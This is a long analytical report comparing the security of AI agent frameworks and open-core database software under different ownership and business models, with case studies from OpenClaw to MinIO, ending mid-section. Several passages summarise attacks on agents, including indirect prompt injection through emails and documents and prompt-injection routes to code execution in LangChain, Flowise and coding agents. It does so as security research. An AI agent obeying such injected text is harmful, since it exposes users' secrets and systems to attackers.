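In February 2026 the paper "Agents of Chaos" started an argument about these defaults. Twenty researchers spent two weeks attacking six OpenClaw agents and found what Steinberger, in his spring post on OpenClaw's blog, called "ugly failures". He didn't dispute the failures, but he objected that the researchers had given the agents administrator rights and broad access to commands, disabled their guardrails, used no sandbox, and then presented the results as what ordinary users would get. The paper acknowledged that the guardrails were off only after the headlines had appeared.

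He added that OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person per agent. Anyone else who can send the agent instructions can use its tools, and the documentation warns against sharing an agent with untrusted people. He is right on this point, and a test with 20 attackers shows little about someone using OpenClaw alone.

His complaint about the missing sandbox is weaker. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, and by May the project's guide listed unrestricted commands as the normal setting for a single user. These documents are later than the study, so the February defaults may have differed somewhat. But most users now get two of the conditions he objected to without choosing them. The administrator rights and disabled guardrails, however, could have made the failures considerably worse.

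Even an agent with a single user can be exposed to instructions from strangers, though. Pairing keeps strangers from giving the agent orders through a messaging app, but it doesn't stop indirect prompt injection through an email or a document.

### An exit without investors

Given the timing, the prospect of an exit probably did not cause OpenClaw's early security weaknesses. Steinberger called OpenClaw a "playground project" and wrote that he had never expected such success. He had no customers to lose and faced little harm to himself if a stranger's computer was compromised. That is enough to explain why he underinvested in security, even if he had no plan to sell.

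For about a month before joining OpenAI, the founder had offers to consider. His potential gain then depended largely on OpenClaw's popularity and his apparent talent, and a company that hires a founder has less reason to inspect the code than one that buys it. OpenClaw introduced pairing and the command that checks settings during that month, although security should have slipped if the theory applied strongly. But a month is a short time, and the public criticism alone might have led to both changes.

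Steinberger has so far remained involved in OpenClaw since joining OpenAI, although the theory suggests that a founder would lose interest after an exit. The notes for the release of 10 November 2026, nearly nine months after he joined, credit him with 11 of its 34 changes, including several that protect credentials. His job at OpenAI includes working on OpenClaw, and his reputation still depends on it. A founder who has sold a company may have neither reason to continue.

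It's harder to say how much of the improvement in OpenClaw's security is due to OpenAI. Security work on the project grew a great deal after February, but so did its use. Tencent, Microsoft and NVIDIA had their own reasons to make it safer and might have helped even if Steinberger had stayed in Vienna. OpenAI clearly contributed the audit and the Codex Security software. It also gave Steinberger a salary, without which he might have had to start a company after all.

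OpenClaw's permissive defaults are the strongest evidence that something other than an exit limits its security. The project is now under a nonprofit that nobody can sell for a profit, yet by default the sandbox is still off and the agent still runs commands without asking. A foundation can want growth as much as a start-up does, since a popular project attracts donors, partners and contributors. The first paragraph of OpenClaw's launch announcement cited 4.5 million new agents a week, and stricter defaults would probably lower that number.

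## Do venture-backed agent frameworks have worse security than others?

There is no good evidence that venture-backed agent frameworks have worse security than others, but nobody has tested the idea properly. OpenClaw's permissive defaults show that a nonprofit can make the same choices as a start-up, though that is a single case. Researchers have studied hundreds of flaws in software that uses language models, but they didn't sort the flaws by who owned the software. Comparisons between individual frameworks rely on incomplete public records, in which the most closely examined frameworks tend to look worst.

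### Hundreds of flaws, but no owners

For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's public database for security advisories that mentioned language models or related software. They found 295 from January 2025 to January 2026, affecting 133 software packages. Of these packages, 84 existed mainly to run or coordinate language models, and they accounted for 226 of the advisories.

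Most of the flaws were familiar types. The most common type let attackers insert their own code into a program. Others let them insert commands, or disguise harmful data as something the program had saved earlier. The researchers found no new type of coding mistake specific to language models, and ordinary code review looks for the types they did find. This weakens one excuse a founder might offer, that agent security is too new for anyone to know what to spend money on.

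The researchers also classified 100 of the advisories by hand according to how the language model was involved. They linked 44 to add-ons, dependencies and other connected software, 20 to agents with too much power, and 18 to prompt injection. More than a third fell into several categories.

About a fifth of the 295 flaws had no fix when the researchers collected their data. The study doesn't record who owns each framework, so we can't tell from it whether start-ups were responsible for more than their share of these. A simple count by framework would also be unfair, because the search was probably better at finding flaws in LangChain and Flowise than in CrewAI, AutoGen or Goose. Only the first two appear among the study's example search terms.

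Much of a framework's risk comes from code that its owner didn't write. *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (Ji, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 known flaws in 49 open-source projects that agents use directly or indirectly. For each flaw, the researchers set up the conditions for triggering it and ran a complete agent task. In 51 cases the flaw had a real effect, such as letting a tool read a file outside its permitted folder. In 32 of those, the effect reached the text the model read next and could influence what the agent did afterwards.

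The researchers chose inputs that would trigger the flaws, so the 51 out of 52 figure doesn't measure how often such flaws cause harm in normal use. The other 19 effects are more useful for comparing owners, because in nine of them the program running the agent removed or replaced the sensitive text before the model saw it. Two frameworks that use the same faulty component therefore start with the same flaw, whoever owns them, but one may contain the damage better.

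### What companies disclose about safety

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) provides the broadest evidence on safety. It searched the public documents of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025, for eight kinds of safety information, such as sandboxing, test results and known incidents. It found no information for 135 of the 240 entries. Business automation products did worst, with 66% of their entries empty, compared with 44% for chat products.

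Investor-funded companies ranked both first and last. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories. Two other start-ups, Moonshot AI and Manus, tied for last with one category each. The business products, which did badly as a group, included agents from IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce, companies that don't need an exit.

The index leaves out frameworks that require programming skills, so it covers n8n but not LangChain, CrewAI or AutoGen. An event such as a new email can start a deployed n8n agent without human involvement. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop one while it runs, but they found the same gap in agents from Alibaba, HubSpot and IBM, all publicly traded companies.

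A careful company may publish very little, so these figures measure disclosure better than they measure safety. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer also says that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying language model. This criticism is particularly relevant to framework companies, which usually don't make the model. They make the parts that turn the model's text into actions, and the missing documents would have described those parts.

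### LangChain: a flaw that lasted two and a half years

LangChain often saves objects, such as messages or records of tool calls, as text and rebuilds them later. It labels its own objects so that it can identify them. A user's data might contain the same label by chance, or an attacker might add it deliberately. LangChain failed to mark such data as ordinary text when saving it, so it could treat an attacker's data as one of its own objects.

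One kind of object made LangChain look for a secret, by default in the environment variables. The attacker didn't need access to the server, because a malicious prompt could lead the model to produce the harmful data.

A researcher at Cyata (2025), a company that sells security for AI agents, privately reported the flaw on 4 December 2025. LangChain's maintainers replied the next day. On 24 December they published an advisory rating the flaw 9.3 out of 10, and by then they had released fixes for two versions of the software. They also changed the default setting so that LangChain no longer looks up secrets in environment variables. LangChain's users got the safer default 20 days after the report, whereas Langflow's users waited 613 days for its code check to require a login.

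LangChain took much longer to find the flaw than to fix it. According to Cyata, it had been in the core of the software for two and a half years, during which LangChain raised $150m in two funding rounds. Anyone could read the code, and developers were downloading it almost 100 million times a month. Earlier researchers had mostly examined the add-ons that connect LangChain to other products. This is evidence against the claim that outsiders soon find serious flaws in popular open-source software.

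LangChain paid $4,000 for the report of the flaw, and its previous bounties had not exceeded $125. One would expect founders who mainly want to protect a clean record to fix known flaws quickly and do little to find new ones. But bounties are only one way to pay for a search, and they don't show how much LangChain spent on its own security staff. The flaw was also hard to see because it was a missing safeguard rather than a faulty line of code, so a company that wasn't considering an exit could easily have overlooked it too.

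There is no public evidence that attackers have used the flaw. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-68664* reproduces an assessment by CISA that lists a working demonstration but no real attacks. This is only slightly reassuring, because CISA once gave a flaw in Flowise the same assessment.

### Flowise: two warnings on the day of the sale

Flowise, like Langflow, runs on a server and lets people build agents in a visual interface. It can connect agents to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. The user enters settings as text, and Flowise converts them into a standard format. In version 3.0.5 and several others, it did this by running the text as code, so anyone who could submit settings could run a program on the server. Langflow's code check had a similar fault, because it also ran text that it only needed to read.

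The security company JFrog made the flaw public on 14 August 2025, the same day Workday announced its purchase of Flowise. The timing may be a coincidence. JFrog's notice, *Flowise JS injection remote code execution* (2025), offers users no way to protect themselves. It also doesn't give the date of JFrog's private report, so we can't tell how long Flowise's founders had known about the flaw or whether Workday knew before it paid.

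Flowise published its own advisory 32 days later, on 15 September, according to GCVE's *GHSA-3gcm-f6qx-ff7p* (2025). NVD's *CVE-2025-59528* lists version 3.0.6 as the fix. JFrog's notice has a different CVE number but describes the same mistake in the same feature, so a count of Flowise's CVEs would probably include this flaw twice.

A week after the advisory, CISA assessed the flaw and listed only a demonstration of an exploit. Attackers began using the flaw the following April, almost seven months after Flowise announced it. Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* reports that VulnCheck traced the first attacks to a single internet address. VulnCheck also found 12,000 to 15,000 Flowise servers on the public internet, including patched ones. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59528* confirms the attacks but still shows CISA's September 2025 assessment.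 The similar entry for LangChain could be just as out of date.

This was the third Flowise flaw that attackers had exploited. One of the other two was also in the MCP feature, and JFrog's *Flowise OS command remote code execution* (2025) also appeared on the day of the sale. At least two of the three flaws were therefore in the code that Workday bought, which fits the theory that sellers leave security problems to the buyer.

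The founders seem to have fixed one important default before they sold. According to GitLab's *Flowise OS command remote code execution* (2025), Flowise had no login by default before version 3.0.1. JFrog's notice from the day of the sale says this affected only certain versions, so a version with a login probably existed by then. But Flowise's September advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *Flowise has unsandboxed remote code execution via Custom MCP* (2025), still describes a default installation without a login, though it may repeat an older description.

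Serious flaws kept appearing in Flowise under Workday. Researchers reported one to Flowise on 26 February 2026, in its tool that answers questions about data tables, according to Zero Day Initiative's *FlowiseAI Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). An attacker could use prompt injection to run code on the server without logging in. GitHub's *CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) dates the advisory and its fix to 15 April, 48 days after the report.

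Eight days later, one of the same researchers reported another flaw of the same type in the same tool. Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) shows that it became public on 9 September with a fix available. By May, Flowise had restricted the MCP feature, but GitLab's *Flowise has an MCP Security Bypass that Enables RCE* (2026) describes three ways around the restrictions, which an attacker could combine to run any command.

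Workday had fixes for Flowise ready when Zero Day Initiative published these findings, whereas IBM had none ready for Langflow in January 2026. But repeated flaws in the same two features suggest that Flowise was fixing each problem as it arrived instead of redesigning the features. Workday is a large listed company, so a founder's hurry to sell does not explain its behaviour here.

### Why CVE counts mislead

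One experiment shows how much the number of security flaws depends on the way people count them. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, built an automated tool that traces how outside text could reach a dangerous operation in an agent, then tries the attack in a realistic conversation. They ran the tool on Goose and four other open-source coding agents and confirmed 44 flaws by triggering each one.

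| Agent | Lines of code | Confirmed flaws | Public CVEs from the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 38,246 | 8 | 4 |
| MetaGPT | 89,012 | 6 | 3 |
| Goose | 106,905 | 12 | 0 |
| Cline | 193,577 | 8 | 0 |
| Roo-Code | 385,891 | 10 | 5 |

Goose had the most confirmed flaws, Aider had the most relative to its size, and Roo-Code had the most public CVEs. A buyer who looked only at public CVEs would have rated Goose and Cline the safest of the five. Goose's flaws may receive CVEs later, since Lv and colleagues withheld the details of flaws that weren't yet public.

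Maintainers also differ in what they count as a flaw. About half of the 12 public CVEs involve attacker-written text that misleads the model, such as instructions hidden in a project's documentation. Under OpenClaw's rules on prompt injection, maintainers might have closed several of these as invalid.

The number of flaws found also depends on who is looking and what tools they have. Lv and colleagues found 11 flaws in Langflow with their own tool, while two older tools found three and none. Even their tool missed five of 20 known flaws in a test on OpenClaw.

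Academic research also focuses on some kinds of flaws more than others. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About two-thirds dealt with attacks through what the model reads, such as prompt injection. Only four concentrated on tool misuse, code injection or sandbox escapes, even though code and command injection were among the most common flaws in the advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected. A framework whose main weakness is in one of these less-studied areas can therefore look safe for years.

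Popular software attracts more researchers and more attackers. Attackers had exploited 12 flaws in Langflow by August 2026 and three in Flowise by April 2026. But Langflow also had 153,000 GitHub stars, while Flowise had about 42,000 when Workday bought it. The two had almost the same number of exploited flaws per star. This is only a rough check, because the dates don't match and stars are a crude measure of popularity, but adjusting for stars removes most of the apparent difference.

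The type of product affects a framework's security record just as much. LangChain is a library, code that developers build into their own programs, so it has no login of its own. If a developer uses it in an application and forgets to require a password, the flaw belongs to the application and isn't added to LangChain's record. Flowise and Langflow are complete servers, so a missing login is recorded as a flaw in the product itself.

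A framework's age can distort a comparison in either direction, because researchers have had longer to find flaws in an older framework and its developers have had longer to fix them. LangChain's flaw was missing from its count of known flaws for two and a half years. Counting it then made the company look less secure in the month it fixed the problem.

### Six kinds of framework side by side

For these reasons, the table compares repair times, exploited flaws and defaults rather than total CVEs. "Not examined" means that this comparison didn't cover the item. The information may well be public, and the framework may have flaws or safeguards that the table doesn't show.

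| Framework | Private report to repair | Flaws attackers have used | Login by default | Sandbox by default | Approval for risky actions | Security policy or audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain (venture-backed) | 20 days for one flaw | None known for that flaw; others not examined | Does not apply to a library | Not examined | Not examined | Has paid bounties; audits not examined |
| CrewAI (venture-backed) | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
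| n8n (venture-backed) | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Available since 2026; default not examined | Not examined |
| Flowise (bought by Workday) | Unknown for the August 2025 flaws; at most 48 days for one in 2026 | Three by April 2026 | Probably since version 3.0.1, but sources conflict | None for MCP commands in 2025; later versions not examined | Not examined | Publishes advisories; audits not examined |
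| AutoGen and Agent Framework (Microsoft) | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| Goose (Agentic AI Foundation) | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Outside researchers confirmed 12 flaws; policy not examined |

The table shows no pattern by ownership, but it has so many gaps that a pattern would be hard to see. LangChain, which has investors waiting for an exit, repaired its flaw faster than Flowise, which belongs to a listed company. These are the only two repair times in the table, however, and each covers a single flaw. LangChain's repair was also easier in one respect, because it could turn off a convenience feature without locking anyone out of a server.

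The 12 flaws an audit found in Goose are weak evidence against foundations. Block wrote much of the code before it donated Goose to its foundation, so the flaws may reflect Block's work more than the foundation's. OpenClaw's default settings are a better-documented weakness in a foundation's software.

Another possible pattern is that frameworks sold by their founders suffer the most attacks, as Flowise and Langflow have. But these two are also the same type of product, a server that runs code for people who build agents on a screen, and such a server would attract attackers under any owner. n8n would be the most useful comparison, because people also build its workflows on a screen and its founder hasn't sold it. The case against selling would be stronger if n8n has had far fewer exploited flaws per user, but if its record is similar, the type of product is probably to blame.

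We also can't conclude that venture funding does no harm. The table has almost no information on two of the three venture-backed frameworks, CrewAI and n8n, and a bad security record at either would change the comparison.

### What a fair test would need

To answer this question, a researcher would have to choose the frameworks before looking at their flaws, and include projects that had failed or lost their maintainers. The researcher would compare code libraries such as LangChain only with other libraries, and servers such as n8n only with other servers. The same auditors would spend the same number of hours on each framework, installing a fresh copy and recording what it allowed a stranger and the agent itself to do.

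If each security flaw is attributed to whoever owned the project when the faulty code was added, most of the flaws found in Flowise in 2025 are attributed to its founders, including those that Workday fixed.

Even then, venture-backed projects would differ from the rest in ways unrelated to exits. Investors look for fast-growing frameworks, and fast growth also attracts attackers and researchers and leads to rushed code. Clement's method for hospital mergers could help by comparing frameworks that have just raised money with similar ones that will raise it a year or two later.

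The test would also need a lot of frameworks. Suppose attackers exploit a flaw in 20% of venture-backed frameworks each year and in 10% of the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference, a researcher would need about 200 frameworks in each group, and there may not be that many with a meaningful number of users. A study could use fewer frameworks if it measured repair times and numbers of confirmed flaws, which contain more information than whether a framework was exploited.

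Auditing now takes fairly little computing time. Lv and colleagues' tool took about 40 minutes per agent, so 400 frameworks would take around 11 days, although experts would still have to check the findings by hand. It would be harder to find out who had funded each project, who controlled it when each flaw was introduced, and when the maintainers first learned of the flaw. JFrog's notices don't give that last date for Flowise, and without it nobody can tell whether the founders knew the framework was unsafe when they sold it.

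## Does selling paid editions leave the free edition less secure?

Selling paid editions can leave the free edition less secure, but unsafe defaults have probably exposed more people than charging for security features has. Most of the evidence comes from databases and storage software, whose makers have sold paid editions of free products for many years.

### What large customers pay for

A company that uses open core has to decide which features to leave out of the free edition. Single sign-on, a common choice, lets employees use one work account for every program, so an employer can shut out someone who leaves by closing that account. User roles limit what each person can see and change, and audit logs record who did what. A business with 5,000 employees can hardly manage without these features, but someone working alone barely misses them, so charging for them brings in money from the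 richest customers and drives away few of the small users who supply the downloads and stars.

Companies lose out when a security feature would benefit them, but not by enough to justify the price of the paid edition. Suppose 1,000 companies use a free framework, and 20 of them would pay $40,000 a year for single sign-on. Including single sign-on in the free edition would cost the framework's owner $800,000 a year. If it would save each of the other 980 companies $2,000 a year in expected losses, they would gain almost $2 million a year in total, but the owner couldn't collect any of that.

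A planned sale may make an owner even less willing to give away a paid feature. If a buyer would pay ten times annual revenue, giving away a feature that earns $800,000 a year would lower the company's price by $8m. But an owner who kept the company would lose that revenue every year, so the sale adds to the incentive to keep charging only if buyers care more about recent revenue than about how long it will last.

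A company can also neglect free users by fixing security flaws only in the paid edition, or by fixing them there first. It can also include a protection in the free edition but leave it off by default, as Langflow did with its login. Unsafe defaults attract users rather than revenue, so even a project with nothing to sell, such as OpenClaw, may choose them.

### Elasticsearch: paying for a login

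Elasticsearch is a search engine and database that many companies run on their own servers. Its developer, Elastic, had venture investors until it listed on the New York Stock Exchange in October 2018. For years the free edition had no login, and Elastic sold that feature as part of a security product called Shield, later X-Pack.

In January 2017 attackers wiped thousands of databases left open to the internet and left ransom notes. Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) counted about 18,000 Elasticsearch servers at the end of that month, and attackers had hit 58% of them.

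Elastic replied in *Protecting Against Attacks that Hold Your Data for Ransom* that the attacks didn't exploit any flaw in the product. By default, Elasticsearch accepted connections only from the machine it ran on, although versions before late 2015 had been open to everyone. Elastic told operators to put their servers behind a firewall or similar barrier, and recommended X-Pack for logins and encryption. One user wrote in *Ransom attack on Elasticsearch cluster?*, a thread on Elastic's forum, "It's a shame that Elastic thinks data security is optional."

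When an operator opened the free edition of Elasticsearch to other machines, it had no built-in way to require a password from them. Free add-ons could fill the gap. Kressin (2019), in *Security for Elasticsearch was always free with Search Guard*, pointed out that Search Guard, a rival security product, had long included nearly the same features for free that Elastic later made free. But an operator had to know about Search Guard and install it separately, and someone who hadn't thought about passwords was unlikely to do either.

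Amazon sold its own hosted version of Elasticsearch. On 11 March 2019 it released a free alternative, Open Distro, with encryption, logins, user roles and audit logs. In *Keeping Open Source Open*, AWS accused Elastic of mixing proprietary code into the free product, and named security among the "critical features missing" from the open-source edition. Amazon also had a commercial interest in depending less on Elastic.

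Ten weeks later, Elastic made encryption, logins and user roles free, but its announcement didn't mention Amazon. Packt Hub quoted a user who had been close to switching to Amazon's version and guessed that the pressure had worked. The timing supports that guess, though Elastic may have been planning the change before March.

These dates give the exit theory less support. Elastic charged for logins until seven months after its stock listing, so it may have wanted to protect revenue before the exit. But Amazon's release came much closer than the listing to the date Elastic stopped charging. Elastic also kept charging for single sign-on after the listing, even though Amazon was giving it away.

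The free login was off by default until version 8.0, released in February 2022, five years after the attacks and almost three years after Elastic made the login free. Only new installations get the safer setting automatically. Elastic's hosted service, where Elastic itself would have had to deal with a breach, already gave every customer a random password in 2017.

### Did fewer servers stay open?

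Several companies scan the internet for open databases, but their methods differ so much that it's hard to find a trend. IBTimes UK's *MongoDB hackers set sights on ElasticSearch servers with widespread ransomware attacks* cites a count of 35,000 exposed Elasticsearch servers in mid-January 2017, almost twice as many as Rapid7 found later that month.

The table below starts with a scan by the Swiss company BinaryEdge, which SiliconANGLE (2015) reported. *Data Breaches Tracker monitor unsecured ElasticSearch servers online* (Paganini, 2021) reports a 2021 scan by WizCase, and *19 petabytes of data exposed across 29,000+ unprotected databases* (Security Affairs) reports one by CyberNews from the same year. The latest scan is by Netlas (2025), which sells scanning services. The table also includes MongoDB, a database whose login feature was always free.

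| Date | Scanner | Open Elasticsearch servers | Open MongoDB servers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | BinaryEdge | More than 8,000 | More than 39,000 | SiliconANGLE |
| January 2017 | Rapid7 | About 18,000 | About 56,000 | Rapid7 |
| March 2021 | WizCase | 5,740 | Not counted | Paganini |
| 2021 | CyberNews | 19,814 | 8,946 | Security Affairs |
| October 2025 | Netlas | About 15,100 | No reliable figure | Netlas |

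The two Elasticsearch counts from 2021 differ by a factor of more than three. Estimates of how much data was exposed vary even more. Shodan's *Elastic Data Exposure Grows to 3.2 PB* put the figure for Elasticsearch at 3.2 petabytes in 2020, over 200 times what CyberNews found a year later.

If the CyberNews count is roughly right, making the login free in 2019 hadn't noticeably reduced the number of open servers two years later. That is plausible, because someone who had never looked for a login wouldn't notice that it had become free.

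The safer default may have helped more. Netlas found no login on 42% of the Elasticsearch servers it reached in 2025, compared with 62% in the WizCase scan of 2021. This is weak evidence because different companies ran the two scans. A secure default can't help every operator. In 2026, Biometric Update's *Open Elasticsearch server exposes 676 million US identity records* described a server that had no login even though it ran version 8.15.2, released long after the default changed. Its owner had either turned the login off or kept the settings of an older installation.

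### MongoDB: a free login that nobody had to use

MongoDB's early versions accepted connections from anywhere and required no password unless the operator set one. According to Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid!*, a user, Roman Shtylman, reported this in February 2012. MongoDB's developers blocked outside connections by default in the most popular installation packages from version 2.6, released in 2014. They extended this to every package in version 3.6, almost six years after Shtylman's report.

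Attackers hit about half of the MongoDB servers that Rapid7 counted in January 2017. Krebs on Security (2017) reported that almost none of the victims who paid got their data back, because rival attackers kept replacing each other's ransom notes.

MongoDB announced the wider change that September, after another wave of attacks and about six weeks before its stock listing. The timing is consistent with a company cleaning up before an exit, but the attacks alone could explain the change. The new default still didn't require a password. Ottenheimer's *New MongoDB 3.6 Security Features* quotes the company's chief technology officer as saying that MongoDB couldn't help people who deliberately opened the database to the network without turning on the login.

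In 2015, BinaryEdge found nearly five times as many open MongoDB servers as open Elasticsearch servers. By 2021, CyberNews found more than twice as many open Elasticsearch servers as open MongoDB servers. MongoDB's safer default is one possible reason for the change, though Elasticsearch had also blocked outside connections by default since late 2015, and its number of open servers still grew.

In 2018, new installations of MongoDB and Elasticsearch blocked outside connections, and neither required a password. MongoDB's users could turn on a password for free, while Elastic charged for that feature. This comparison is the best evidence that Elastic's price did some harm, but it isn't conclusive, because Elasticsearch was also becoming more popular and Shodan credits the ransom attacks with reducing MongoDB's exposure.

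Still, a login can be missing even when no vendor charges for one. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found no login on 91.8% of the internet-facing MCP servers it tested. It attributes this to a setup command that creates a server without a login, and compares the command with Elasticsearch's early defaults. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers that corrected its automated results for false alarms, put unauthenticated exposure at only 6.8%. The studies evidently measured different things, but both recommend making authentication the default and requiring a deliberate choice to turn it off.

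### What agent products give away

Agent products divide their features much as databases do. The table shows the main security and safety features of four products, based on the companies' 2025 documentation and price lists. Companies revise these lists often, so some features may have moved since.

| Product | Free | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| n8n | Login, two-factor authentication, a command that looks for risky settings | Single sign-on, project roles, sending logs to a monitoring system, keeping keys in a separate secrets manager |
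| Flowise | Login for a single account, steps that wait for a person's approval | Single sign-on, user roles, audit logs |
| LangChain and LangSmith | Approval before an agent uses a tool, monitoring for one user | Single sign-on, user roles |
| CrewAI | A person's review of the agent's answer | Single sign-on, user roles, audit logs |

n8n and Flowise are complete servers, and neither charged for a basic login, as Elastic once did. LangChain's free code library and CrewAI's free framework have no login of their own. The free controls were uneven, however. CrewAI's review came when the agent had finished its task, so it could catch a bad answer but not an email that the agent had already sent.

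The paid features may matter more for agents than for databases, because when something goes wrong, an audit log may be the only way to find out what an agent did. Free users of n8n also had to keep their keys on the n8n server. The keys were encrypted, but as with Langflow, an intruder who controlled the server could probably read them. A separate secrets manager makes keys easier to replace after a break-in, but it doesn't remove that danger, since the server still has to fetch them.

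However, single sign-on would have prevented few of the attacks known so far on these frameworks. Langflow's users could have had a login without paying, and the Flowise flaws that attackers exploited were coding mistakes.

### MinIO: repairs for the paid product only

MinIO is the clearest case of a free edition that stopped receiving fixes. Its software stores files for other programs, and investors valued the company at more than $1bn in 2022.

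In 2025 MinIO removed the administration pages from the free edition's web console. The paid edition started at $96,000 a year, according to Futuriom's *MinIO Faces Fallout for Stripping Functions from Open Source Version* (2025). When users complained, a MinIO developer replied that a whole team worked on the console, including security testers, and that duplicating this work for the free edition was hard. Removing the pages inconvenienced operators but didn't make the free edition less secure, because they could still use typed commands and there was less code to attack.

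That autumn, MinIO also stopped supplying ready-to-run copies of the free edition and published only its source code. MinIO's *RELEASE.2025-10-15T17-29-55Z* (2025) fixed a flaw that let some users exceed their permissions, and MinIO told everyone to upgrade immediately. People who ran MinIO in containers (packages that include a program and everything it needs to run) had to build the new version themselves. The fix was free, but systems that relied on downloading new copies automatically wouldn't have received it.

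In *MinIO Again Under Fire for Source-Only Decision*, Borisov recommended looking at other open-source products and quoted a user who thought it was "time to fork and build". One reader asked why an open-source community would object to getting source code. The question was fair for experts, but many people who run free software never build it themselves.

InfoQ (2025) reported that in December 2025 MinIO stopped adding features to the free edition and said it would consider critical security fixes case by case. MinIO archived the project on 13 February 2026, according to Docker's *MinIO End of Life*. Docker sells extended support for MinIO, so it benefits when users worry about the loss of maintenance.

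A critical flaw became public the following month. An attacker who knew a secret that MinIO shared with a company's login system could pose as any user, including an administrator. MinIO (2026) rated the flaw 9.2 out of 10 and fixed it on 17 March in AIStor, its commercial product. GCVE lists every open-source release from November 2022 to the last one as affected, but gives a fix only for AIStor. Anyone may write a patch for the free code, and some users could move to AIStor or pay a company such as Docker. The rest still had the flaw and no official update to fix it.

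MinIO at least disclosed that the free edition was affected. It could have fixed AIStor quietly, which would have given attackers less information but left free users unaware of the danger.

### Cal.com: closing the code for security

Cal.com, which makes software for booking meetings, closed its source code on 14 April 2026 after publishing it for five years. Pumfleet (2026) gave security as the only reason in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, arguing that AI can now search public code systematically for flaws, so publishing it was increasingly like "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault".

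Cal.com released a separate free version, Cal.diy, for hobbyists. By Pumfleet's argument, people who install it are running code that attackers can easily search. Pumfleet also wrote that the company had made major rewrites to its production code, including the parts that handle logins and data, and Cal.diy appears to lack the latest work on logins.

FOSS Force (2026) called the move "security through obscurity", meaning that it hides weaknesses instead of removing them. A reader added that AI was getting better at reconstructing source code from finished programs, which would soon make all software effectively open. That objection is weaker for a service like Cal.com, because its most sensitive code runs on the company's own servers and attackers never receive a copy. Hiding that code probably slows attackers down, although copies of the older code will still circulate.

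apenwarr's *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (2026), a post about an onstage conversation with Cal.com's chief executive, argues that AI is also helping open-source projects defend themselves, by finding bugs and writing fixes faster than people can review them. Outsiders can do this work for an open project, as AISLE did for OpenClaw, while a closed-source company has to pay for the whole search for bugs itself. Cal.com may also have had a commercial reason to close its code, since doing so makes the product harder for competitors to copy.

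### Do paid editions fund security for everyone?

Supporters of open core argue that revenue from paid editions funds security staff who fix flaws in both editions, and some evidence supports this. Elastic's security team designed the safer default in version 8.0 for people who run the software themselves, including those who pay nothing. MongoDB employed a head of product security when it changed its default. MinIO fixed the October 2025 flaw for everyone, even while it was withdrawing from the free edition. A small company without revenue would have struggled to pay for much of this work.

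But these examples don't show that free users are better off than they would be under another business model. Nobody appears to have compared open-core products with similar free software from foundations or large companies. Elastic and MongoDB were also slow, even though both had paying customers throughout.

The argument is strongest when both editions share most of their code. As the model by Arora and colleagues implies, a company then gains little by withholding a finished patch from free users. Once the editions separate, the company has to repair and test each flaw twice, and only the paid edition's repair brings in money. MinIO stopped repairing its free edition. Cal.com now has a similar problem because some repairs to its rewritten login code won't work in Cal.diy.

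In 2025, n8n and Flowise kept the code for their free and paid features in the same public repository, so a fix to the shared code could reach free users as soon as it reached paying ones. A new owner could end this arrangement because the licences don't require anyone to publish future fixes.

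## Can customers, acquirers and government buyers demand better security?

The usual licences don't require an owner to keep publishing fixes, but a large buyer can make continued fixes a condition of payment. Buyers have seldom used that power to improve free software. Acquirers pay less for a company when they know it has had a breach, and customers ask for certificates, but these may not cover the code that most people download. The US government began asking its suppliers for written assurances in 2022 but exempted free downloads, and it withdrew the rule in January 2026.

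### What an acquirer can find out

Acquirers usually start due diligence on a software company by asking the seller about past breaches, insurance claims and unresolved flaws. They then hire specialists to scan the code for open-source components and check those against databases of known flaws. Testers may also try to break in. With an open-source framework, an acquirer can do much of this before contacting the founder.

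Langflow's best-known flaw would have been easy for a buyer to find, since it was reported on GitHub before either sale. It isn't public whether DataStax or IBM noticed the flaw before buying, or whether it affected what they paid.

Inspection is much less useful against flaws that nobody has found, such as the one that sat in LangChain for two and a half years. It can also miss a past break-in if the seller kept poor records. The maker of a free framework often can't tell an acquirer how many people run the software with unsafe settings, because it doesn't know who its users are.

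Contracts are supposed to cover what inspection misses. The seller gives warranties, for example that the company has had no undisclosed breach. The acquirer may hold back part of the price, often around a tenth, for a year or so to pay for any claims. Sellers try to limit these warranties to what they know, which gives a founder a reason not to look for problems. In larger deals, insurance often replaces most of the held-back money, so the founder has less to lose if a warranty turns out to be false.

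A one-year holdback may also be too short. If DataStax had held back money for 12 months from the day it announced the Langflow purchase, Langflow's founders would have received it five days before a working attack appeared online. With the same terms for Flowise, Workday would still have held the money when attackers began using one of the flaws it inherited, about eight months after the sale. In either case, the money would have compensated the acquirer, not the users whose passwords were stolen.

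### Yahoo's price before and after

In July 2016 the telephone company Verizon agreed to buy Yahoo's internet business for $4.83bn. In September Yahoo announced that hackers had stolen data from more than 500 million accounts in 2014. In December it disclosed a 2013 attack on more than a billion accounts, according to The Jordan Times' *Yahoo slashes price of Verizon deal $350m after data breaches*.

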